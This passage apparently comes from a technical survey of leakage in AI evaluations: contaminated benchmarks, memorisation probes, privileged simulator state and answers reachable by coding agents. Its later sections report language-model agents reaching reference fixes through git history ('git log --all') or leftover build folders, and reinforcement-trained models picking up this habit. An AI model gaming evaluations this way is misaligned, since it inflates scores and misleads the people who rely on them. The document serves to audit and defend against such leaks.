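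Questions that researchers write after the event have a different bias, because news reports cover what happened far more than what didn't. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Weak classifiers exploited such shortcuts to reach over 80% accuracy on this dataset's yes-or-no questions.

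Search tools can return later information even when the researcher restricts results by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from January through September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated results can leak later information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, probably because of the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A simple keyword search would avoid the ranking problem but find less.

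Leakage can also come from the model's own memory. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this *parametric leakage*. Hiding later documents doesn't prevent it, because the model's weights already contain the outcome.

A backtest without leakage may still be unrepresentative. Of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, 3,220 come from a single database of armed conflicts. Many questions may also depend on one event, such as a presidential election. A model that confidently bets on the right winner can then top the ranking without being the best forecaster. Paleka and colleagues argue that these faults make existing results hard to trust, but do not show that correcting the faults would lower any published score.

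### Tracing leaks through code

Some kinds of overlap are visible in the code. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a static check for notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its output. In the paper's opening example, a program creates 200 rows of data with 10,000 random features each and randomly gives each row one of two labels. It keeps the 25 features that best match the labels across all 200 rows, then splits the rows into training and test sets and trains a classifier. Because the labels are random, the accuracy should be about 0.5, but the program reports 0.76. With 10,000 features, some match the labels by chance, and because the program used the test rows to choose among them, these chance matches raise the test accuracy.

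The tool finds such leaks in five steps:

1. It traces how data passes from one variable to the next through assignments and function calls.
2. It classifies the operations along the way. *Row-wise* operations, such as replacing missing values with a fixed number, handle each row separately. *Cross-row* operations, such as computing a mean or selecting features, combine information from many rows. *Duplicating* operations create new rows from old ones. Yang and colleagues labelled the functions of popular data-science libraries by hand.
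3. It works out which datasets are related. A dataset is related to the one it came from. Two datasets from the same source count as unrelated by default, on the assumption that the programmer split the source properly. They count as related if a row-wise operation produced one of them, since that keeps every row, or if the source contains duplicated rows, since a random split would scatter the copies across both sets.
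4. It finds the function calls that train or evaluate models and links each model to its data. Data that the program evaluates more than once counts as validation data, and data that it evaluates only once counts as test data.
5. It applies three rules. There is *overlap leakage* if a model's training data is related to all the data used to evaluate it. There is *preprocessing leakage* if the training data contains the result of a cross-row operation on data related to the evaluation data. There is *multi-test leakage* if the notebook evaluates models but never on data that it uses only once.

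In the noise example, preprocessing leakage occurs because feature selection uses all 200 rows, including the test rows, and its result enters the training set. Splitting the data first and selecting features using only the training rows removes the leak.

Yang and colleagues checked the tool against 100 notebooks that they had labelled by hand. It could analyse 94 of them, and it judged each for the three types of leak. Of these 282 judgements, 262 (92.9%) were correct. This figure overstates how well the tool detects leaks, because most of the judgements were of cases with no leak, and a tool that never gave a warning would have been right 79% of the time. Of the tool's 41 warnings, 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 leaks. An auditor can therefore generally trust its warnings, but can't assume that a notebook without warnings is free of leaks.

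They then ran the tool on 107,603 public notebooks from GitHub and detected leaks in 29.6% of them. The true share may be higher, since they had found leaks in 40 of the 100 notebooks they labelled by hand. The tool doesn't measure how much a leak affects a model's score, though. One of the most common sources of preprocessing leakage was scaling all the data together, which barely changed scores in Roth's experiments.

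The method would miss most of the overlap in an agent pipeline. A language model usually appears in the code as a call to an outside service, so there is no training step to trace or training data to compare with the test. If a developer reads the failed runs and rewrites the prompt by hand, the code doesn't show that those runs influenced the prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their tool can't detect that earlier versions of a notebook used the same test data. In the τ-bench case, the examples came from a separate file, so tracing the code would show that the file's contents went into the prompt, but not that they matched test tasks.

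The tool also assumes that programmers split their data properly, and it ignores dependence between rows, such as the order of events in time. It therefore can't detect tasks that are unrepresentative of what the evaluation claims to measure. It is still useful where an agent's developers use ordinary data-science code, for example to train a model that chooses which tool the agent uses. A version for agents would have to treat prompts, example files and the agent's stored memory as training data.

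### Duplicates and dates

A search for duplicates compares content, so it can find overlap that can't be traced through the code. It would have caught the τ-bench examples before anyone paid for a run, and an auditor can use it to find repeated Sokoban boards. The search should compare finished levels as well as seeds, because two seeds can produce the same level. It should also look for near-copies, such as rotated boards or reworded tasks.

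Pretraining data can be checked for overlap only when it is available. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that compared benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model. They searched for duplicates automatically, had experts check the matches, and found leaks in 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Such a match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model remembers it.

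When the training data is secret, dates are the main static evidence. Prathifkumar and colleagues also cite Aleithan and colleagues, who found that 94% of the issues in SWE-bench predate the training cut-offs of the most common language models. These issues could therefore have been in the models' training data, but the dates don't prove that they were.

The stated cut-off can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that November. Its first answer didn't identify a meeting, but it gave the correct date when they wrote in the prompt that its cut-off was November. They acknowledge that this might have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting. A safer limit is the model's release date, as long as the developer doesn't later change the weights or add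 recent facts to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request).

### Testing what a model remembers

A *memorisation probe* is a dynamic check that gives a model too little information to solve a task and measures how often it succeeds anyway. Liang and colleagues gave ten models the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing, without showing them the code or a list of files. On SWE-bench Verified, the models named a correct file in 60% to 76% of tasks. They did so for 50% to 68% of newer issues from the same repositories, and for at most 53% of issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas.

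They also deleted the functions that the official fix had changed from the file and asked models to write them. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appeared in the official code. The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on the other projects. In a third probe, models saw only the code that came before a changed passage and had to continue it. The models reproduced at least one passage of the official fix exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks. This result is hard to interpret without a comparison on other code, because some short changes are easy to predict.

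Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test with two Claude models. They used SWE-bench Verified, BeetleBox (a set of issues from other projects), and two batches of SWE-rebench, which regularly adds new issues. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 when it was given only the issue text.

| Tasks | Named every edited file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% |
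| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% |

The model named every edited file more than five times as often on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox, but part of that gap may come from the tasks. In 31% of BeetleBox tasks the model named some of the edited files but not all of them, against 8% on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that more of BeetleBox's fixes involve several files, which makes a complete list harder to produce, although remembering the fixes would also help a model to complete the list. The model named at least one edited file only 1.7 times as often on SWE-bench Verified. When it also received a list of the repository's files, it named at least one correct file in 87.2% of the January 2025 tasks and 83.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. This last comparison is an exception to Prathifkumar and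 colleagues' claim that results on SWE-bench Verified are always significantly better.

A control model makes a probe much more convincing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of the text of maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a popular benchmark, word for word, while the control, Llama3.1-8B, completed 3.8%. Both scored zero on LiveMathBench, a newer set, where a general ability to guess the rest of a problem would also have helped Qwen. The control also shows that the baseline can be above zero. Given 80% of the text, Llama exactly completed 3 of the 30 problems from a 2025 contest held after its release.

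### Fresh and altered tasks

Probes show what a model remembers, but not how much its memory raises the score. To measure that, an evaluator needs tasks that test the same ability and that the model can't have seen. Wu and colleagues used this approach to investigate why reinforcement learning had improved Qwen's maths scores even when the rewards were random. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards still helped, but random ones gave no reliable improvement. They conclude that the earlier gains came from remembered benchmark problems. The probe supports this, but the new test isn't a perfect match, because being new isn't the only way long sums differ from competition problems.

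Evaluators can also alter existing tasks. Liang and colleagues describe EvoEval, which uses language models to change the meaning of standard programming problems so that a remembered solution no longer works. For reinforcement learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) takes agents trained only on the original versions of 17 Atari games and tests them on modified versions. Changing the details of a task without making it harder is difficult. If an agent scores lower after a game's rules change, this may be because it hasn't learned to adapt, rather than because it had memorised anything. An evaluator can check whether the altered version is harder by giving both versions to people, or to an agent that has seen neither.

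### What else could explain a gap

A model may do better on old tasks because they are easier or their descriptions contain more clues, not because it memorised them. In 27% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the issue text contains a file path or an import statement, which names a module to load and so hints at the file. Liang and colleagues removed these tasks and the pattern remained. Differences in text length are harder to remove. Instructions in RefactorBench, one of their comparison sets, average 15 tokens, while issues in SWE-bench Verified average 451, so the low scores on RefactorBench are weak evidence of memorisation elsewhere.

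General familiarity with a project also helps a model find the right file. In Liang and colleagues' study, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 8 points higher than the best score on newer issues from the same repositories, which was 15 points higher than the best score on issues from other projects. Much of the gap may therefore reflect knowledge of the repositories rather than of particular tasks. This is a leak if the claim is about a company's private code, but not if it is about new bugs in those 12 projects, because the model would still have that knowledge.

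The comparison with newer issues may also understate how much the models had memorised. Liang and colleagues chose issues that mostly appeared after SWE-bench's data was collected, not after the models' training cut-offs, so some of the models could have seen those issues too.

A poor baseline can make a model seem to remember outcomes when it doesn't. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines models that read central-bank statements to help forecasters. One of its probes gives the model only a date and asks for an outcome that appears only in later text. Scoring the answers against chance can mislead, because if inflation rose in most of the quarters tested, a model that always answers "up" will beat a coin toss without remembering anything. A better comparison uses models from one family whose training data stops at successive dates. If each model does better on events before its own cut-off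 than on events after it, and the point where accuracy drops moves with the cut-off, memory is the most likely explanation. Even then, a single year may contain too few different outcomes to show whether a model remembers individual quarters.

### Which check to use

Static checks can establish whether a test overlaps with the material that went into the agent if the auditor can see both. This is usually possible for example files, game levels and the agent's own code. Selection problems also require static checks, because running another agent on the same unrepresentative tasks will reproduce the bias. For a closed model's pretraining data, static checks can show only that overlap was possible, and the best evidence comes from fresh tasks with a control model. An auditor can run a probe with little effort to decide whether those tasks are worth building, but should not subtract its result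 from the score, because a model that remembers which file to edit may still have to work out the fix.

| Suspected problem | Best first check | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks in example files or training levels | Static: search for exact and near duplicates | Run the agent without the examples, or on new levels |
| Leaks in data-processing code | Static: trace the data, then read the code by hand | Split the data first and repeat the experiment |
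| Test tasks in a closed model's pretraining data | Static: compare dates, to find tasks at risk | Compare fresh and old tasks, with a control model |
| Prompt or scaffold tuned on the test | Static: read the version history and experiment records | Run the final agent once on an unused test set |
| Too many tasks from one source, or tasks filtered by a model's failures | Static: compare the selection with the claim | Reweight the results, or add the missing tasks |
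| Forecasts of past events | Static: check whether each question could have had another answer by now | Ask about events that haven't happened yet |

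## Privileged state in reinforcement-learning environments

An agent that has never seen the test tasks can still have an unfair advantage during a run. A simulator keeps every fact about its world in memory, including facts that a real robot or a human player would have to discover. If the agent can get these facts in a way the claim conditions rule out, its score overstates what it could do elsewhere.

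### Hidden state

Researchers usually describe such a task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The agent receives an observation *o*, as in the Gymnasium interface, but not the environment's full state *s*. Its policy π(*a* | *o*) gives the probability of taking each action *a* after observing *o*. An agent with memory can base its choice on all its past observations and actions.

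*Privileged state* is hidden-state information that the claim conditions exclude but that the agent can read in its observation *o* or infer from the course of an episode. Suppose a robot has to fetch a key that is equally likely to be in any of four closed rooms, and the score is how often it tries the right room first. By guessing, it succeeds 25% of the time. If a programmer has left a field called `target_id` in the observation that contains the number of the room with the key, a trained policy learns to go to that room and succeeds 100% of the time. The leak therefore inflates the score by 75 percentage points. What the robot learns by opening doors is not privileged, because the claim conditions allow it.

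In this example, a first-choice success rate reliably above 25% proves there is a leak. Most tasks have no such known ceiling, so an auditor has to look for the leak directly.

### Simulator variables in the observation

Programmers build an agent's observations from the simulator's variables and can easily include too many. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) compared navigation agents that saw images with agents that received only the distance and bearing of their goal as numbers. The agents given only numbers did surprisingly well when they used larger models. The researchers supplied these numbers on purpose, but if a programmer left them in beside a camera image, a high score would be poor evidence that the agent could navigate by sight. The same numbers would be legitimate for a delivery robot that has satellite positioning and an address.

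Privileged state can also enter an observation indirectly, without having its own field. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports three such faults in its own simulated robot tasks, which test how much a policy has to remember. In one, the camera frame came a step late, and policies appeared to succeed without using memory. In another, the arm's resting pose still depended on an object's hidden mass. In the third, contact between the gripper and the object left traces of less than a millimetre in the data, which were enough to infer the mass with 79% to 93% accuracy.

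The researchers then added a leak on purpose. In this task, a robot arm sees which slot an object belongs in and has to remember the slot until it places the object. During the wait, they shifted the object's reported height slightly up or down depending on the slot. They trained 16 policies for each size of shift. Average success was 59% with no shift, 83% with 2 mm and 96% with 8 mm. Shifts of 0.5 and 1 mm made no clear difference. The 2 mm shift was no larger than the sensor noise, but it lasted for the whole wait, so a policy could average the noise out. An auditor reading a list of the observation's fields would have seen only an object's height, which a real robot might well measure.

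People can also disagree about what counts as privileged. *RegHarness* (2026), a study of agents that write code to control robots, counts privileged data as leakage if it reaches the policy's code or the text the model sees during a run. It exempts constants that someone chose based on the shape of the simulated objects, as long as they did not copy the values. An audit under this definition found no leakage. A stricter auditor might object that a grip width chosen to suit a simulated cup still contains information about that cup, which the agent would not have for an unfamiliar one.

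### Seeds and fixed layouts

An agent that can read a simulator's seed may be able to work out the whole layout, including the parts it can't see. An agent that has memorised its training levels, as some did in CoinRun, doesn't need the seed to know those layouts. If the layout never changes, an agent can memorise it and act without using its observations.

CALVIN is a benchmark in which a robot arm follows chains of five instructions. In training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the standard test always puts them in the same places. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) drew new starting positions from the training range and changed nothing else. The average number of tasks completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14 for the policy X-VLA, by 0.75 for GR-1 and by 0.50 for RoboFlamingo.

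Jiang and colleagues attribute these drops to overfitting, because the new positions were at least as familiar from training as the old ones. But the old, fixed positions may also be easier than average. Jiang and colleagues note that later policies lost more, as one would expect if developers had gradually tuned their methods to the test. However, a higher score can also fall further. RoboFlamingo's published score was only 2.48, so its drop was about a fifth of that score, compared with a quarter for X-VLA.

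### Deterministic dynamics

In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always has the same result. If every episode also starts in the same state, the state at step *t* depends only on the actions so far:

*s*ₜ = *f*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

An agent can then succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of actions, without perceiving anything.

The best-known example is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games whose original version had no randomness. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the Brute, an algorithm that exploits this lack of randomness. It records the action sequences it has tried and the rewards that followed, repeats the best sequence so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the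 time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is *sticky actions*. At every step, the environment repeats the agent's previous action with probability ς instead of executing the new one. With ς = 0.25, a memorised sequence in which the action changes 20 times has a 0.75²⁰ (about 0.3%) chance of running exactly as planned. The table shows average scores with and without sticky actions for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen.

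| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it scored far lower than DQN on both. But a small drop in score is not evidence of memorisation, because sticky actions can also make a game harder for an agent that watches the screen. A third method, which also learns from the screen, lost 18% of its score in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders.

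Random starting states are a weaker remedy. Some researchers begin each episode with a random number of idle steps, but the rest of the episode is still deterministic, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones does disrupt memorised sequences, but it can also ruin good play. In Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the player off the pyramid. Sticky actions do less damage because the agent can correct course at the next step. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, turns them on by default. In its experiments, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but the stronger of two agents stayed ahead.

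Later benchmarks had the same weakness. *SMACv2* (2022) examined the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of agents must win a battle. The researchers trained policies that saw only the agent's identity and the time step, with no information about allies or enemies. These policies did well on a range of maps, and training failed to produce a good policy on only four.

Determinism isn't a leak if the situation the claim describes is equally repeatable. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), a real robot estimates where an object is and then replays a recorded motion without further feedback. This works for many everyday tasks, but not as well for folding fabric, where the robot has to keep adjusting to how the material moves.

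### Time limits

An agent that knows when the time limit will cut off an episode can exploit that knowledge. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. An agent that knows the remaining time jumps on the last step, for a return of 1. Without that knowledge, the best an agent can do is stay in A, for a return of 0. If the episode continued for ten more steps, the agent that jumped would end up with a return of −9.

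In Hopper, a standard task, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward. When Pardo and colleagues told the agent how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall, which gained it some extra distance.

Whether giving an agent the remaining time is a leak depends on what the score is used to show. If a task has a real deadline, the remaining time is legitimate information. Pardo and colleagues argue that agents should receive it in such tasks, because otherwise they can't distinguish situations that differ only in the time left. But if the score is taken as evidence that a robot can keep moving indefinitely, the clock is privileged state. For tasks of that kind, they propose treating a time-out during training as an interruption and still counting the rewards the agent could expect afterwards. A Hopper agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to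 hop for at least a million steps.

Removing the clock from the observation doesn't always close this channel, because an agent with memory can count the steps if the time limit never varies. An evaluator can vary the limit unpredictably, or let some episodes run past it and keep scoring. A clock also makes determinism easier to exploit, because a policy without memory can use it to keep its place in a memorised sequence of actions, as the StarCraft policies could.

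### Privileged information in training

Developers often deliberately give agents privileged information during training, which is legitimate as long as the agent doesn't have it during the test. Typically, a *teacher* policy receives extra information, such as the exact friction of the ground under a simulated walking robot, and a *student* policy learns to imitate the teacher using ordinary observations.

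Training with a privileged teacher can help a student learn, but it can't give the student facts about a new episode. In the key example, a teacher that reads `target_id` always goes straight to the right room. A student without that field sees the teacher choose each room equally often for no visible reason, so the student's first choice will still be right only 25% of the time.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, apply the idea to language models that use tools. Their privileged information comes from successful runs by a stronger model. It consists of that model's tool calls, with or without the arguments, or of hints that the model in training writes after reading the run. The same network serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes this information. Training maximises

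*J* = α *J*(teacher) + (1 − α) *J*(student)

where α sets the balance between the two. The teacher's term rewards it for succeeding with the information and penalises it for behaving too differently from the student. The student's term makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's successful runs without seeing the information, with a similar penalty for diverging from the teacher.

The best version of the method raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on new travel-planning tasks to 44.1%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The student had no privileged state in these tests, so access to it can't explain the gain. The scores may still be somewhat too high, because the researchers reported each training run's best results over three consecutive checkpoints. They scored the competing methods the same way, so this affects the comparison less.

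Penaloza and colleagues also measured what they call leakage, where the model mentions the privileged information in its messages. They counted a run as leaking if their detector found any of a set of terms such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged info". The share of leaking runs rose during training for all three kinds of information. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each occurrence reduced the share only modestly and did not noticeably change task performance. When the student was tested, the share did not rise during training.

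The detector shows whether a model mentions the privileged information, but not whether the model uses it. A teacher can copy a tool call from its prompt without writing the word "hint", and a penalty on certain words may only teach it to avoid them. An auditor should inspect the inputs the student received during the test to find out whether privileged information inflated its score.

### Tracing each field to its source

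The main static check is to follow every field of the observation back through the code to the variable it comes from. The auditor then asks whether the agent could get that value, at that moment and with that precision, under the claim conditions. For the robot looking for a key, the result might be:

| Field | Source | Available under the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| `position` | The robot's exact coordinates in the simulator | Only roughly, since a real robot has to estimate its position |
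| `distances` | Simulated range sensor | Yes, if the sensor can't see through closed doors |
| `target_id` | The variable that places the key | No |
| `steps_left` | The harness's time limit | Only if the real task has a deadline |

This check can find stray variables, seeds and clocks before anyone runs the agent. It would probably miss Li and colleagues' late camera frame, because the image does come from the camera. It also misses determinism unless the auditor examines how the simulator chooses starting states and computes the next state. It can't show whether an agent is counting steps. *Avalon-M1* reports that many kinds of leak in its training environments were first found in runs, not in code review.

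### Probing and shuffling

An auditor can test whether observations contain a hidden fact by training a classifier to predict the fact from them. Li and colleagues did this for the robot arm without the added leak. During the wait before placement, the classifier identified the slot 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The observations should be recorded from a reference policy, because an agent can store information in its own body. One of Li and colleagues' policies held the arm in positions about 2 cm apart depending on the slot, so a classifier could have predicted the slot from that policy's runs even if the environment leaked nothing.

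Examining the agent's memory instead proved unreliable. Li and colleagues reasoned that a policy that places the object correctly while storing little information must be getting the answer from its observations. They fixed a rule based on this idea in advance, but it flagged only one of 96 runs. They later flagged policies that placed the object correctly even though their memory failed a test for the slot. This caught 11 of the 15 successful policies with the 2 mm leak but only 4 of 16 with the 8 mm leak, which had raised success the most.

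A classifier shows that information is available, but not that the agent uses it. To test whether the agent uses it, an evaluator can *shuffle* the field, giving each episode the value from another one. In the key example, `target_id` is then unrelated to the key's location, and success falls from 100% to 25%. The evaluator should keep the swapped value for the whole episode, or swap the whole sequence if the field changes over time. Shuffling can miss a leak if another field contains the same information, so shuffling related fields together is safer.

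The score after shuffling isn't always what an agent would get without the field. Suppose the key is in the kitchen 70% of the time and in each of three other rooms 10% of the time. An agent that follows the shuffled field is right with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. An agent trained without the field would learn to try the kitchen first and be right 70% of the time. Shuffling therefore suggests an inflation of 48 points, but for a claim about what the training method can achieve, the inflation is 30 points. Measuring the latter requires retraining the agent without the field.

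### Replaying actions and changing seeds

In a *blind replay*, the evaluator records the actions from a successful episode and repeats them from the same starting state, ignoring all observations. If this works, the task can be done without perception, but that doesn't prove leakage, because some tasks are easy to do blind. *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports a test in which a real robot replayed demonstrated motions with the objects returned to roughly their original positions. Success ranged from 40% to 100% across four tasks, with egg flipping at 100%.

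A failed replay doesn't rule out memorisation either. *DexArena* (2026) replayed 4,112 successful demonstrations of robot-hand tasks in the same version of the simulator, from the same starting states, and only 78% succeeded again. The rate was 98% for opening and closing objects but 65% for insertion and assembly. Success tended to be lower in tasks with more contact, where small differences in the simulation probably matter more. An agent that had memorised a motion and made only slight corrections could pass such a task even though an exact replay would fail. Training a blind policy, as in the StarCraft study, is a stronger test but requires a whole training run.

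Changing the seed is easier, but it tests only what the seed controls. When Jiang and colleagues drew new task sequences from CALVIN's official generator, scores changed by at most 0.11 tasks, far less than when they moved the blocks. An auditor who had tried only new sequences would have found nothing wrong. New seeds also fail to expose a stray field like `target_id`, because the field is correct in every new episode, so the agent still scores 100%.

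### Why a masked policy may fail

The simplest test is to *mask* a field by replacing it with a constant, but the result can be hard to interpret. If `target_id` numbers the rooms from 1 to 4 and the evaluator sets it to 0, the policy receives a value absent from its training. It might stay in the hallway and score 0%, which is worse than guessing. Part of the drop would then come from the unfamiliar input, so the evaluator would overestimate the leak. If the numbering starts at 0, the same mask sends the agent to the first room every time, and it scores 25%.

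Jiang and colleagues object that two earlier audits of LIBERO, another robot benchmark, changed scenes and instructions beyond what the training data covered, so the lower scores might only show that the policies generalise poorly. Shuffling a field, or resampling it from the values seen in training, avoids unfamiliar values but can still produce unfamiliar combinations of fields.

Blanking out an input may make a trained policy fail merely because the input is missing, which can make the task seem to require it. Training a new policy without the input avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues did this to test whether LIBERO requires a robot to understand its written instructions. They trained a small model that receives a code for each task instead of the instructions. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on the benchmark's four parts and came within one percentage point of the best published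 result on three of them, which suggests that LIBERO doesn't require language understanding. The scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best of several checkpoints tested.

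## Answers within reach of language-model agents

A language-model agent with a command line can search for information, whereas a simulated robot receives a fixed set of observations. The agent can open most of the files in its container and, if it has network access, search the web. In a coding task, the most valuable thing it could find is the *reference solution*, the change that the project's developers made to fix the bug. The agent may come across it in the task description, a leftover copy of the code, the project's git history or a website.

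### Fixes in the task description

Sometimes the bug report already contains the fix, so the agent doesn't need to search for it. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 SWE-bench tasks that an early agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, had passed. In 82 of them (32.67%), the report or the comments below it spelled out the solution. One SymPy report included the exact code needed for the repair. The proportion was almost the same on SWE-bench Verified (37 of 112).

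When Aleithan and colleagues removed every pass they considered suspicious, the agent's score on the full benchmark fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. Leaked solutions account for 3.6 of those 8.5 points. The rest comes from weak tests and from 35 passes with no confirmation in the logs. The 3.6 points are an upper limit on the effect of leakage, since the agent might have fixed some of the 82 affected bugs without the leaked solutions.

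That agent is obsolete, but evaluators still use the same bug reports. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several in SWE-bench Verified that describe the fix word for word and name the files to change. It calls this "arguably allowable", which is true for some claims, such as a prediction of how well the agent will fix a company's own bugs. People who report bugs often suggest a fix, so the company's reports will include some suggestions too, and the score is too high only if they are more common in the benchmark. Comments on the reports are more suspect, because developers may have written them while working on the fix. Showing the agent only the original report avoids that part of the leak.

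The problem was clearer in SWE-bench Pro. People wrote its instructions specially for the benchmark, and some of the instructions included details copied from the reference solution. One specified which block of code to change, around which function call. A user reporting a new bug would not have known these details. Dan and colleagues replaced the instruction with a description of the error that the program should raise.

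An auditor can find these leaks by reading each task description next to its reference solution. A language model can do the first pass, but someone has to check its findings. In Dan and colleagues' audit, engineers rejected 26 warnings of leaked solutions and repaired or removed 22 tasks that did leak them. To measure how much the leaked details help, an evaluator can delete them and run the agent again.

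### Copies of the solution in the container

A harness creates each container from an *image*, a saved file system with the project and its software already installed. If the benchmark's makers remove the solution from the main source folder but leave it elsewhere in the image, the agent can copy it back.

*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with reinforcement learning, describes two such cases. In CodeWorld, one of the training environments, a model found the missing code in `build/lib`, a folder left over from packaging, and copied it into place. In a run on the benchmark FeatureBench, it took the code from a second source folder and repaired the import errors. The researchers then deleted build files, installed copies of the projects and duplicate source folders.

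The same fault affects other kinds of task. Wang and colleagues list answers shipped with the test among the major flaws of WebArena, which tests web navigation, and MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.

The static check is to search the image for strings from the reference solution:

1. Collect the lines that the reference solution adds to the code.
2. Discard lines that already occur in the original code, and short ones such as `return None` that could occur anywhere.
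3. Unpack any compressed packages in the image, because an ordinary text search can't see inside them.
4. Search every file that the agent has permission to read.

A match on several distinctive lines is strong evidence that the answer is within reach. Finding no match is weaker evidence that it is out of reach, because the search misses compiled, encrypted or reworded solutions. Wang and colleagues' auditing tool, BenchJack, includes static rules for examining the scripts that build images. These rules only assist an AI auditor, because fixed rules miss many kinds of flaw.

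Some clues contain no text from the solution. Jain describes a task about a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program. The task's image included a working copy of jq built after the bug was fixed. The agent tried to reproduce the bug and couldn't, so it inferred that a fix already existed and began looking for it. An auditor can catch this problem by running the steps in the bug report inside the image and checking that the bug appears.

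### The SWE-bench history leak

The best-known leak of this kind came from the way git stores a project. Each *commit* is a snapshot of the project that points back to the one before it. Branches and release tags are names that point to particular commits. The command `git log` lists the current commit and its ancestors, while `git log --all` also lists the commits that every name in the repository points to, and their ancestors.

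For each task, SWE-bench's setup script downloaded the whole repository, reset the files to the commit before the fix, and removed the repository's link to GitHub. The fix no longer appeared in the files or in the ordinary `git log`, but the tags of later releases still pointed to later commits. An agent could see those commits with `git log --all` and display the changes in any of them with `git show`. Git's *reflog*, a record of where the repository has recently pointed, also led to the newest commit at the time of the download.

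The leak came to wide attention in September 2025, about two years after the benchmark appeared, when Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, posted a report titled "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation" on SWE-bench's GitHub page. The benchmark's maintainers replied that they had believed their code hid the later commits. They said they had read many transcripts without noticing the problem because only recent models exploited it, and only in a small fraction of runs. That estimate came from a quick preliminary search, so the number of affected runs is unknown. The maintainers then removed the later history from the images, and according to Jain they did further cleaning in early 2026. SWE-bench Pro had the same leak.

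One of the maintainers suggested that newer models had picked up the habit in the later stages of training, which is close to Gui's explanation. A model that happens to find the fix in a training task's history earns the reward and becomes more likely to look there again. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a tendency to earn rewards by looking at future commits, based on an experiment in which another model, Qwen3-32B, was trained on uncleaned images. The experiment counted phrases such as `git log --all` in the model's runs, so it measured attempts, some of which may have found nothing.

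Copies of the official images made before the correction still exposed the answers. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues write that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the fix from the history. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developers had used outdated images that still contained future commits. They reran the evaluation in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

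Judging by these figures, the leak changed far fewer results than the number of copied answers would suggest. On 500 tasks, 81.4% is 407 passes, and a quarter of those is about 100. If the model had failed all of these tasks without the leak, it would have scored about 61%, but the corrected score is only 26 passes lower than the original. Either the model could solve about three quarters of these tasks itself, or some of the runs that looked at the history did not copy from it.

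*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks used to evaluate the Laguna models leaked solutions through git history or web search. The developers removed the leaked history from the affected images before running the evaluations. They then checked their runs with an AI judge and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking.

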